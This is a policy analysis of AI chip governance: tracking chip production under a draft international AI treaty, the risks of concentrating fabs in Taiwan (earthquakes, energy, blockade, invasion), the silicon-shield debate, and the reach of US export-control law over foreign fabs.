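Arms control offers some precedent for inspecting chip factories. The START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Such rules can also apply to private companies. A 1998 US law, for example, made American firms comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. But a foundry has more to lose from a leak than the operator of a missile base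 does, because its commercial rivals could use what inspectors learn.

Under the draft treaty, a plant that inspectors cannot track must stop making AI chips until they can. Other governments could confirm a complete shutdown from satellite images and electricity use, and Barnett and colleagues rate this method as highly ready. The host government has to give the order and accept the lost sales and jobs, so halting a plant is the most politically demanding step.

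A halt to AI chip production would be easier to target at the packaging stage than at the fab. Leading-edge fabs also make phone and PC processors, so inspectors trying to stop only AI chips would have to distinguish them from the other chips on the line. CoWoS packaging capacity goes almost entirely to AI chips, so stopping it would affect little else. Packaging is still mostly done in Taiwan, so this is also the stage where concentration gives governments the most control over AI chips in particular.

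None of these steps requires new features inside the chips. Barnett and colleagues give a low readiness rating to checking that every new chip has built-in means of governing its use, because the technology has no working prototypes.

### Why Barnett wants production to stay concentrated

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could end governments' ability to restrain AI, including losing track of new chip production. Barnett rates this loss as difficult to reverse, the middle of his three ratings. That seems right, since a country with working fabs, machines and trained engineers is unlikely to give them up. He also expects that with more untracked chips, advances in algorithms would be more dangerous and states would be more likely to refuse international checks.

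He calls the concentration of the supply chain "a governance asset that should be actively preserved" because new chips would enter the market from fewer sources and inspectors would have fewer plants to cover. He does not object to every new fab, but his minimum condition is that chipmaking equipment should go only to countries likely to comply with a future system of checks. TSMC's plants in Arizona and Japan could meet that condition more easily than a new industry in a country that rejects inspections.

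Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so he advises governments to act early. There is also no evidence showing whether a fifth or a tenth country with advanced fabs would be too many. His paper considers only how concentration affects control. It does not estimate what the world would lose if production in Taiwan stopped, so it can show that concentration has value but not that the value exceeds the risk.

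Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The draft treaty, the 2024 verification report and the readiness ratings also came from people who worked there. The institute's researchers want governments to be able to halt the development of superintelligence, and tracking chips is very important to that aim, so their agreement with one another adds little independent support. No government has yet tested the full system they propose.

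### Which part of enforcement fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask which parts of an AI agreement would become unworkable as dangerous AI needed less computing power. They assume the agreement limits compute, and reason that any group of chips large enough to break the limit must be supervised. Governments then have to supervise the chips they know about, make sure new chips go only to supervised sites, and find existing undeclared chips.

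Koopmanschap and Barten find that tracking new production works well whether the agreement covers clusters of 100,000 chips or of 100, because each chip has a record from the fab onwards. If tracking fails, governments can stop production as a last resort, because so few plants make the chips, memory and packages. Secret fabs would be harder to prevent if simpler chips were enough for dangerous AI, but a fab would still be larger and easier to find than a data centre that broke the same limit.

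Finding undeclared chips is the first part of tracing to fail. A site with computing power equal to about 10,000 H100 chips draws roughly 10 megawatts and usually has distinctive cooling equipment, so satellite images can reveal it. The smaller the site, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their detection limit of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The draft treaty's cut-off of 16 chips is still far below anything satellites could find, so governments would have to rely on sales records, inspections and informants.

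Supervising known chips also remains workable, since in the worst case inspectors can cut the power to the whole site. But it becomes more expensive as the limit falls and more owners come under the rules.

Production tracking makes the search for hidden chips easier because it stops the hidden stock from growing. Governments would have to search thoroughly only once, when the agreement began, rather than for each new generation of chips. Every year without tracking adds to the number of chips they would have to find.

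But Koopmanschap and Barten examine only technical feasibility. They assume that governments carry out every measure successfully, and they leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes, which a new host country would affect. Their result therefore shows that production tracking can still work when compute requirements fall, but not that it would still work with more governments involved. Of the eight proposals they compare, six include production tracking and only three include inspections of fabs.

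### Millions of chips are already in use

Tracking new production does not cover chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could match 15.7 million of them (78%) to their owners, but it had located the buildings that housed only 15%, although its search covered only very large sites.

Outside researchers could trace the owners of a high share of AI chips without any power to demand records, because a few designers sell most AI chips to a few very large buyers. This supports the argument for concentration. The locations of only a low share are known, so inspectors would still have much work to do.

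The other 4.5 million chips include 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Barnett estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so a million would be enough for at least ten such projects if somebody brought them together. There is no evidence that anyone has. The untraced chips probably belong to many small owners, so the estimate is best read as a rough upper limit on what a hidden project could use.

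Growth in production partly addresses the problem of chips that already exist. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If that is right, the chips that existed in mid-2025 would provide a tenth of the total by mid-2027 and about 1% by 2030. Governments that mainly want to keep a rival from catching up could worry less about old chips each year.

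Growth in the total number of chips does less to help a treaty that bans training above a fixed size because, as the draft treaty's commentary points out, the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Old chips would matter for as long as they worked. The draft would therefore make governments search for them, using reporting duties, sales records, power data and whistleblower protection. Scher and Thiergart think this could bring a significant fraction of them under monitoring, given strong political support. The existing stock is a serious weakness for a treaty, but it also strengthens the case for starting to track new chips soon.

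### Better algorithms need fewer chips

Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train an AI model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year as researchers find more efficient methods. If it falls far enough, the number of advanced chips a government can trace will matter much less.

The difference between those estimates is large enough to decide the argument. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100 chips to train today and the requirement falls threefold each year, it will reach 10,000 chips, roughly the smallest site that satellites can reliably reveal, in about two years, and the draft treaty's cut-off of 16 chips in about eight. If the requirement falls sixtyfold each year, it will reach those levels in about seven months and two years. This calculation keeps the training time fixed and assumes a steady trend, whereas real progress comes in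 jumps. The draft treaty's commentary cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven.

Sastry and colleagues reply that better algorithms help everyone, including those with the most chips. As long as more compute still produces better models, the most capable ones will come from a small number of developers whom governments can regulate through their chips. This argument supports rules aimed at the most advanced models of the day, but not rules aimed at a fixed danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, because the compute needed to provide that help keeps falling. Some specialised models already need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the compute used to train models like GPT-4.

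The draft treaty would restrict chips and also research on more efficient algorithms. Its commentary calls the research restriction controversial and normally a bad idea, but argues that a halt would fail without it. Barnett accepts that control through chips would probably become impossible if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. A concentrated supply chain can therefore give governments some years to act, but how many depends more on how fast algorithms improve than on where TSMC builds its fabs.

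### Concentration may not last

Production of logic dies for AI chips is already due to spread to Japan by about 2030. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the period in which concentrated production makes hardware controls practical is getting shorter. Built-in controls may not be ready in time, since Ansari cites estimates that they would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had begun in April 2026, when the paper appeared, they would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034, when the new fabs in Arizona and Japan should already be running.

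Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the next few years. TSMC's building plans, which keep most of its new plants in Taiwan, support this view. Registries, audits and inspections could start before built-in controls are ready. Early tracking would also help with those controls. According to the draft treaty's commentary, engineers could add them to existing chips in one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Ansari suggests that the controls need not be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors could tell if someone had tampered with them. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard.

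A new fab complicates tracking much less if an existing company runs it in a country that already takes part in controlling AI chips than if a new company runs it in a country that doesn't. A TSMC fab in Arizona gives inspectors another site to visit, but the same company keeps the records and the United States already plays a large part in controlling AI chips. TSMC's 3 nm fab in Japan would add a government whose consent inspectors need. Rapidus would also add a new company, with its own customers and records. Inspectors could count the chips made by China's SMIC only if Beijing agreed. Scher and Thiergart argue that verification is easier when fewer governments have to take part, and they favour limits on the spread of chipmaking equipment partly for that reason.

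## What a halt in Taiwan would do to chip supply and to control

Concentrating advanced chip production in Taiwan makes it easier for inspectors to count AI chips, but it also means that one event there could stop nearly all new ones. Spreading production insures against such a halt, and its value depends on how long the halt might last and how much of the lost output plants elsewhere could replace. TSMC has so far lost only hours or days of output to earthquakes. It could lose a year or more to a blockade or an invasion, and there is no past case to learn from.

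Chip buyers have been slow to pay for production outside Taiwan themselves. Mickle's New York Times investigation, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, describes a classified briefing in July 2023 at which US intelligence chiefs told the heads of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm that China might move on Taiwan in 2027. The companies still placed no significant new orders for American-made chips, which cost over 25% more. A company that paid the extra alone would be at a disadvantage every year, while a halt would hurt its rivals as much as itself. Governments have therefore had to use subsidies and tariff threats to get the plants built.

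### Earthquakes and accidents

The earthquake of 3 April 2024 was the strongest in Taiwan for at least 25 years. TSMC had more than 70% of its tools running again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day, according to Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. Its EUV machines were not damaged. TSMC scrapped some unfinished wafers and lost about NT$3 billion, which Reuters' *TSMC estimates losses of $92.4 million due to Taiwan earthquake* (2024) gives as $92.4 million.

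A weaker earthquake, of magnitude 6.4, cost TSMC more when it struck southern Taiwan on 21 January 2025. TSMC (2025) estimated its losses from the earthquake and several aftershocks at NT$5.3 billion net of insurance, but left its outlook for the year unchanged. The loss was about $161 million, according to Reuters' *TSMC sees Q1 revenue near lower end of guidance* (2025), or roughly 0.6% of the quarter's revenue. TSMC makes much of its 3 nm and 5 nm output in southern Taiwan, so the scrapped wafers may have been more valuable. In December 2025 a magnitude 7 earthquake off the north-east coast led TSMC to evacuate staff in Hsinchu, though PhoneArena's *TSMC's facilities hit by earthquake at Hsinchu science park in Taiwan* reported that its safety systems were working normally.

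TSMC's most serious earthquake of 2026 was in Japan, where a magnitude 7.1 shock on 28 July killed at least 13 people and forced the company to evacuate its Kumamoto fab. Mint's *Japan's quake shakes Kumamoto, the city anchoring TSMC's ₹1.91 lakh crore expansion* reported that work restarted that evening, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026) reported that the fab was back to normal a week later. Focus Taiwan's *Japan quake seen having limited impact on TSMC Q3 revenue* (2026) put the cost of a shutdown at about $14 million a week, or 0.03% of TSMC's quarterly revenue. The loss was small because the fab makes only older chips, but TSMC's planned 3 nm fab will stand on the same site. Production in Kumamoto is still exposed to earthquakes, but a single earthquake is very unlikely to stop production in both Taiwan and Kumamoto.

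A supplier can also fail. In late 2026 a fire and explosions killed two people and burned about a third of a Panasonic plant in Hsinchu county. The plant makes the copper-covered sheets used in circuit boards for AI servers. A Russian news report, *Уничтоженный взрывами завод Panasonic ставит под угрозу стабильные поставки серверов* (2026), cites TrendForce's estimate that the fire could affect about 4% of the world's supply of high-grade sheets, and gives several months as the likely time for repairs and customer approval. The disruption from this one fire may therefore last longer than all of TSMC's recent earthquake stoppages combined.

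The evidence so far suggests that earthquakes of the size TSMC has experienced since 2024 are a poor reason to spend tens of billions of dollars on fabs abroad, though a much stronger one could still strike directly beneath Hsinchu or Tainan.

### Power and fuel

Taiwan's energy supply is a more serious weakness. The island imports about 95% of its energy, and gas produced nearly 48% of its electricity in 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Iran war tests Taiwan's energy resilience*. TSMC uses almost 10% of Taiwan's electricity. Miller writes in *Usines de puces électroniques* that during the island-wide blackouts of 2021, the voltage dipped at TSMC, which ran backup generators to keep production going.

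The 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel tested this weakness. By March, ships could no longer carry gas through the Strait of Hormuz. Qatar had supplied about a third of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas, and Taiwan held only about 11 days of gas in reserve. The government bought replacement cargoes, and the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, ruled out rationing (Shan and Khan 2026, *No power rationing required*). In June the state energy company CPC still expected no Qatari cargoes before early September (Liu 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). Supplies were nevertheless stable in late July, when the government was planning for winter (Chuang 2026, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*).

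Helium was another worry, because fabs use it to cool wafers and tools. Taiwan's chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Miller warned that approving a new supplier takes months. Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week* described a smaller risk, since the United States and Australia could also supply helium. It quoted a Bloomberg analyst who expected chipmakers to favour AI chips in a shortage because those chips earn more. TSMC's output doesn't seem to have suffered much. By October it had raised its forecast of sales growth for 2026 to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026).

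Taiwan coped because ships from other countries could still reach it. A blockade would cut off those replacement cargoes too. The government could give fabs priority for whatever electricity was left, which might cover TSMC's 10% share for a time. But most of the remaining power stations also burn imported fuel, and fabs need a steady supply of imported gases, chemicals and spare parts.

### Blockade and invasion

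Bloomberg Economics (2026) describes how a blockade might begin with China announcing that ships and aircraft must submit to its customs inspections. China could then use its coast guard to enforce the rule, stopping only some ships or nearly all. Bloomberg Economics considers a total blockade unlikely, partly because it could lead to war without giving China control of Taiwan. It also expects that a full blockade would last much less than a year before other countries broke it or China lifted it.

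An invasion would probably start with missile strikes and cyberattacks. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial areas, so the fabs could be damaged even if China tried to spare them. Mickle notes that Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters, lies next to beaches well suited to a landing. Fabs that survived might lose power or data connections, and engineers might not come to work. Bloomberg Economics doesn't think war is imminent, but it sees the risk rising as China's military grows stronger.

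An accident could also lead to a confrontation. *How the computer chip shortage could incite a US conflict with China* (Barnes, 2022) describes a war game by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that began with an unexplained failure at three Taiwanese foundries. In the game, nobody could tell whether China had caused the failure with a cyberattack, and the uncertainty set off a crisis between the United States and China.

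### What a halt would cost

In 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association hired the consulting firm McKinsey to study what would happen if companies could no longer get chips from Taiwan. In a confidential report that the New York Times later reviewed, McKinsey estimated that US output would fall by 11%, or $2.5 trillion, and China's by 16%, or $2.8 trillion. One reason for caution is that the association's members stood to gain from subsidies for American fabs, and Biden administration officials who wanted those subsidies had encouraged the work. However, the association did not try to win support by publishing the figures. The method is not public, so it is hard to say why McKinsey's estimates are higher than later ones.

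Bloomberg Economics published its first two estimates in January 2024 and new ones in February 2026. *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024), by the Japanese banking group MUFG, sets out the first two. The table gives the fall in output in the first year.

| Estimate | Event | World | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2022 | Loss of Taiwan's chips | Not reported | 11% | 16% |
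| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | Blockade | 5% | – | – |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | War | 10% | – | – |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | One-year blockade | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.9% |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | US-China war | 9.6% | 6.6% | 11% |

The 2026 war scenario would cost the world about $10.6 trillion. It would hit South Korea hardest among the large economies outside the fighting, with a fall of 23%.

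Both 2026 scenarios start with the loss of Taiwan's chip production. Bloomberg Economics puts this at 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips and 31% of less advanced ones, based on 2024 capacity, and assumes that factories that use chips cut their output in step with the shortage. In the blockade scenario, output of advanced electronics such as smartphones falls by 60%, and output of cars and home electronics by 30%. The war scenario adds a complete end to US-China trade, a halt to China's chip exports, damage to shipping across East Asia and a financial shock about as large as the one after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Output of advanced electronics outside China then falls by 75%.

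Estimates of the damage depend heavily on the assumption that production falls in proportion to the chips lost. The loss would be smaller if manufacturers redesigned products or saved scarce chips for the most valuable ones, but it could be larger because one missing chip can stop an entire production line. Bloomberg Economics calculates that a war would cost more than 15% of world output if all chip-dependent production stopped. It also warns that a collapse in AI investment could make the financial shock worse than its model allows. For simplicity, it models a full year, although it considers a war of a few months plausible. A long halt would probably cost trillions of dollars, but the exact figure could easily be wrong by half.

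### A year without new AI chips

If all chip production in Taiwan stopped for a year from early 2027, chips that had already left the packaging plants would keep reaching customers for up to about eight weeks. Deliveries would then fall to what packaging plants elsewhere could produce, at most about a tenth of the normal number.

They couldn't expand quickly either. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, points out in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that getting a chip working on another foundry's process takes years. TSMC's Arizona plants could keep making dies, but for now the dies would pile up without packaging. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) would also become scarcer, because newer stacks use a base die from TSMC.

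Buyers would have few spare chips. McKinsey thought in 2022 that many big technology companies had enough chips in stock to operate for several months, whereas Bloomberg Economics expects stocks to run out within weeks. The shorter estimate seems more accurate for AI chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have told investors that demand for AI computing exceeds supply, so they have little reason to stockpile chips.

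The 20 million or so AI chips already in use would keep running, so AI services would continue, but their growth would slow sharply. If the world's AI computing power normally grows tenfold in two years, as in the 2025 forecast in the previous section, it reaches about 3.2 times its starting level after one year. With only a tenth of the usual new chips, it would grow by about a fifth, leaving the world at the end of the year with a little under 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. If computing power normally only doubled each year, the figure would be 55%.

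Phone makers would fare worse because they sell new devices and can't earn much from old ones. Bloomberg Economics estimates that Apple could lose over 90% of its iPhone sales in a war. AI companies could probably outbid other buyers for the remaining advanced wafers, but governments might give priority to cars, medical equipment or weapons.

The length of the shortage would depend on the cause. After a blockade that left the fabs intact, restarting exports could take months, though the stored Arizona dies would need only packaging. After a war, companies might have to rebuild the fabs, which would take three to five years. All the projects would be waiting for the same EUV machines. South Korea would be the best alternative source, but a war would also disrupt its ports. A halt after 2028 would do less harm if the planned American packaging and memory plants open on time.

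### What would happen to control

TSMC is the best place to count new AI chips, and a halt would leave inspectors who relied on its records with few to count. A larger share of new production would come from other companies, including China's SMIC, whose chips inspectors can't count. Washington also couldn't threaten to punish a buyer by withholding chips that nobody was making.

A halt would make existing chips more valuable, which would encourage owners to resell or smuggle them. A few million already have no known owner. It would help inspectors in one way, because with hardly any new chips arriving, the hidden stock would stop growing. Tracking new production would also stop that growth, whereas a halt would do so at enormous cost and would not stop SMIC's production.

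The other possibility is that Taiwan's fabs would survive under Beijing's control. This is unlikely after an invasion, which Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, argued would destroy the fabs or leave them unusable. But if a blockade forced Taiwan to surrender politically, the buildings, staff and customer records could all survive. Bloomberg Economics suggests that Washington might then extend its export controls to the island and press American and allied companies to stop supplying machines, parts and software. The fabs would gradually fall behind. Until then, because production is so concentrated in Taiwan, Beijing could decide which countries received most of the world's AI chips.

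A long halt would also change how chip production spread afterwards. Governments that had just lived through a severe shortage would want their own fabs quickly and might care little about who could inspect them. A modest, planned expansion now in countries that already cooperate on controls would give those governments less reason to rush. It would serve control as well as supply security, because it could prevent a larger and less orderly spread later.

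### The silicon shield

There is a serious argument that concentrating chip production in Taiwan makes a halt less likely. The "silicon shield" is the idea that the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips protects Taiwan from attack, because China would lose chips it needs and the United States would have a strong reason to intervene. An essay published by Project Syndicate at the end of 2022 argued that TSMC could move only so much production abroad before Taiwan lost this protection. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, published a case for Taiwan to go further and build an "AI shield" by also becoming indispensable to AI infrastructure and governance.

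The cost estimates give the idea some support. In Bloomberg Economics' blockade scenario, China loses 8.9% of its output, nearly three times the share the United States loses, mostly because of the chip shortage. That would give a Chinese leader who cared mainly about growth a strong reason to leave Taiwan alone.

It is much less certain that such economic losses would deter China from attacking Taiwan. In 2021 American chip executives doubted that Xi Jinping would attack because it would damage China's economy. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told them that countries would seize territory even if it hurt their economies. One war can't show what China would do, but it does show that economic loss is not a reliable deterrent. *Costly Conflict*, from the United States Institute of Peace, treats how much loss Xi would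 accept as unknown.

China's behaviour in 2022 also counts against a strong version of the shield argument. In August, China fired missiles near Taiwan and simulated a blockade after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. Chinese companies still had broad access to advanced chips then, because the United States did not announce its sweeping chip controls until October. Their dependence on chips did not prevent these threats, though it may have affected the odds of war. Bloomberg Economics attributes Xi's restraint to a slowing economy, an untested military and a difficult international situation, and doesn't mention China's need for chips.

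The American side of the shield has a different weakness, because Washington is trying to reduce its dependence on Taiwan. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wants 40% of Taiwan's chipmaking to move to the United States. According to the Lowy Institute article, Taiwan's strength in chips can also be used to extract concessions from Taiwan. But Kung forecasts that Taiwan will still have far more advanced capacity than the United States in 2036, so Washington will probably have a large stake in the island for at least another decade. The shield is best treated as one of several deterrents that China would weigh, and probably a weaker one than the risk of military defeat.

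### Thompson's case for selling chips to China

If dependence on TSMC gives China a reason for restraint, export controls weaken that reason, as Thompson argued in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (February 2025). He observes that the controls have pushed China to use SMIC's chips while the American AI industry has come to rely completely on TSMC, so China has less to lose from TSMC's destruction and the United States has more.

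He worries more about what happens if the controls succeed. Suppose the United States were close to AI that gave it a decisive military advantage, and China had no way to catch up. The fabs behind that advantage are within range of Chinese missiles. Beijing could destroy them without landing troops, and waiting would make its position worse. The Project Syndicate essay raised a simpler version of this worry in 2022, warning that a complete cut-off might leave China with "nothing to lose by invading".

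Thompson would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let Huawei have its own chips made at TSMC. He would tighten the ban on selling chipmaking equipment to China, so that SMIC fell behind and Chinese companies came to rely on Taiwan again. He would also have Washington pay for Intel to become a real alternative for American AI companies. He accepts that this would "unleash" China in AI, and calls some of his proposals dangerous. But he doubts the United States can keep China out of advanced AI in any case, and cites the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

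Thompson would sell China the computing power that the controls on AI chips exist to deny it. His proposal conflicts less with chip tracking. If TSMC made Huawei's chips, they would be counted with Nvidia's, whereas inspectors cannot reach SMIC's output. Washington would give up the power to refuse China chips but would know more about what China had. Thompson and Barnett both support restricting chipmaking equipment, Barnett to preserve control and Thompson to preserve China's dependence.

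Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and one of the best-known opponents of chip sales to China, compared them at Davos in 2026 to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson replied in *TSMC Risk* that the comparison leaves out Taiwan, because a nuclear arsenal doesn't depend on factories that the other side can easily destroy. Amodei's objection is about what China could do with the chips, and it is still a serious one even if Thompson is right about deterrence. Denying China chips has a fairly direct benefit, since less computing power means fewer or smaller AI models, but the benefit of selling them depends on how Xi would weigh a future shortage, which nobody outside Beijing knows.

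Thompson's plan also needs China's cooperation, which was uncertain even for the small H200 sales that Washington allowed in February 2026. A government that expects another cut-off will keep funding its own chip industry, however many foreign chips its companies can buy. Chips already delivered also stay in China, and a country that had bought several million of them could endure a one-year halt more easily than one that had bought none. Sales might therefore reduce the harm China would suffer from an attack as well as increase it.

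Thompson's warning is strongest if the United States is far ahead and China has no way to follow, which is the outcome some supporters of the controls hope for. If the controls only slow China down by a year or two, Beijing has much less reason to gamble on a strike. Spreading production would reduce the danger in both cases, because destroying the fabs in Taiwan would no longer stop American AI once the United States could make finished AI chips at home in large numbers. But domestic production would also give Washington less reason to defend the island, which is why many people in Taiwan want the newest processes to stay there.

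## Which governments can restrict what a chip factory sells

Thompson's proposal and Amodei's objection to it both assume that the US government decides whether a chip made in Taiwan may go to China. It usually does, even though the factory is Taiwanese and the chip may never pass through the United States. No American ally has comparable power. Whether the US government would keep this power as production spreads depends on whose laws apply to a factory, its machines and the chip's designer.

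### Four ways to require a licence

A government that requires an export licence for a sale can block the sale by refusing the licence. Until 2026, US officials reviewed almost all applications to sell restricted AI chips to China with a presumption of denial. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a March 2025 study by Allen and Goldston for the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes four kinds of control by what triggers the licence requirement.

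A control list describes goods, software and know-how by technical specification. The US list sets performance limits for AI chips, and a company can design chips that fall just below them. After the first limits took effect in October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly weaker chips that the US government judged almost as good for training AI models. Washington extended the list to cover them a year later.

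An end-user list names buyers instead of goods. The US version, the Entity List, includes Huawei and SMIC, and exporters need a licence to send Huawei even ordinary components. A listed company may be able to buy through an unlisted affiliate. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Within two months it suspended the change until 10 November 2026 because of trade talks with China, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

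End-use rules restrict sales based on what the buyer will do with the goods. Many countries require a licence for any item, however ordinary, that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 the United States applied this kind of rule to fabs in China that make advanced chips. For logic chips, it first defined "advanced" as 16 nm and below.

The fourth kind restricts what a country's own citizens and companies may do. An American engineer needs a licence to help an advanced fab in China even if every machine in it is foreign-made and not subject to export controls. US allies restrict their citizens' work under export law only when that work involves weapons.

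List controls normally apply when goods leave the country, so a company can avoid them by making the goods somewhere else. In 2019 Japan began to require licences for certain chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. A World Bank analysis cited by Allen and Goldston found that Japanese firms legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. A government that relied only on list controls could lose control over a chipmaker in the same way if the company supplied a customer from a fab abroad.

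### How US law reaches a fab in Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) closes this gap for the United States because it covers goods made abroad. It has several versions for different products and buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, sets out the version for AI chips in its regulations, *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. This version covers a chip made in Taiwan if three conditions are met.

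1. The chip, or the computer that contains it, meets the technical description of a restricted AI product.
2. The chip is the direct product of listed US software or know-how, or it comes from a plant in which a "major component" is itself such a product. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.
3. The seller knows that the chip is going to a restricted destination such as China, or to a company anywhere in the world whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

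TSMC's fabs in Taiwan meet the second condition because they use machines from the three large American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, report that BIS restated the parent-company condition in May 2026, when it was unclear which of its AI chip rules still applied. A year earlier, BIS had announced it would withdraw a much broader rule that would have required licences for AI chips going to most countries. Washington can therefore add or remove restricted destinations without any change in where the chips are made.

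A June 2026 settlement with Bosch, the German engineering company, shows how far the equipment condition extends. Two of its German subsidiaries sold Huawei about $72 million of sensors and software between 2020 and 2024. The sales fell under the version of the FDPR written for Huawei, which has a similar equipment condition but covers ordinary products as well as AI chips. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), Bosch made the key parts of most of the sensors in Germany, on machines from a non-American supplier. The sales still needed US licences because those machines were the direct product of listed US technology. BIS considers listed equipment essential if it is used in any stage of production, from engineering to quality checks.

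Bosch's staff had confused the FDPR with an older rule that depends on how much controlled American content a product contains. Under the FDPR, a product can need a licence even if it contains no American parts. The company paid about $36 million, roughly half the value of the shipments.

The condition on software and know-how matters for AI chips because most of their designers are American. A chip that TSMC makes from Nvidia's design files is very probably a direct product of US technology, whatever machines TSMC uses. The equipment condition matters mainly for chips designed elsewhere, such as those Huawei ordered from TSMC before the US government blocked such sales in 2020.

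In December 2024 BIS wrote new versions of the rule for high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines. South Korea did not qualify for an exemption because Washington judged that the country had no equivalent controls. Samsung and SK Hynix therefore need US licences to send restricted memory from South Korea to China.

### What could weaken that reach

A foundry could escape the equipment condition only by equipping a fab without listed US technology. It would have to replace more than its American machines, because the Bosch case shows that European and Japanese machines can also trigger the condition. It would also need substitutes for inspection and testing tools. Nobody is known to have built a leading-edge fab this way. Even if someone did, Nvidia's chips would probably still fall under US law because of their design, so the fab would mainly help designers who used neither American software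 nor American know-how.

A host government that refuses to cooperate is a more immediate problem. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US controls, but SMIC has kept making AI chips for Huawei because Beijing rejects the US claim and Washington had already imposed many of its penalties on both companies. Bosch, which has a large American business to protect, disclosed its violations voluntarily. TSMC also has much to lose, since American customers provide most of its revenue. The FDPR works best on companies that would lose a great deal by ignoring it, so it might work less well on a state-backed foundry that sells mostly at home.

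A friendly government could also resist US controls. Since 1996, EU law has forbidden European companies to comply with certain US sanctions, such as those on Cuba. That law does not cover chip controls, but a host government could pass a similar one that did. TSMC would then have to break either US or local law. Taiwan is unlikely to pass such a law while it depends on American military support.

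There is already such a dispute over chipmaking machines. The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American controls on machine sales to China. If they did not, Washington would expand the FDPR unilaterally, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". The outlet is Chinese state media and has an interest in publicising quarrels between Washington and its allies, but EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026) also reports Dutch resistance. The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

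### Do controls push suppliers to remove US technology?

CSET argued in 2022 that rules like the FDPR work in the short run but give companies a reason to "design out" American technology in the long run. A Japanese toolmaker that wants to sell freely to China would do better to build machines without American technology. If enough suppliers did this, new fabs could fall outside US law. CSET recommended that the United States avoid unilateral controls on chipmaking equipment and agree on common rules with allies instead.

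The evidence that American toolmakers have moved production abroad is stronger than the evidence that anyone has removed American technology. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of KLA's major floor space outside the United States rose from zero to 67%, and that of Applied Materials rose from 13% to 40%. CSET attributes this to foreign acquisitions, skilled workers and proximity to customers in Asia, and found no company that publicly blamed trade tensions. But the three largest American toolmakers had told investors that they could supply restricted Chinese chipmakers from their foreign factories if necessary.

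Applied Materials was later penalized for a move of this kind. It had shifted assembly and testing of some machines to South Korea after Washington put a customer on the Entity List. BIS held that the machines were still American, and in February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the sales. Offshoring alone is a poor way around US rules because it does not remove the American technology in a factory's products.

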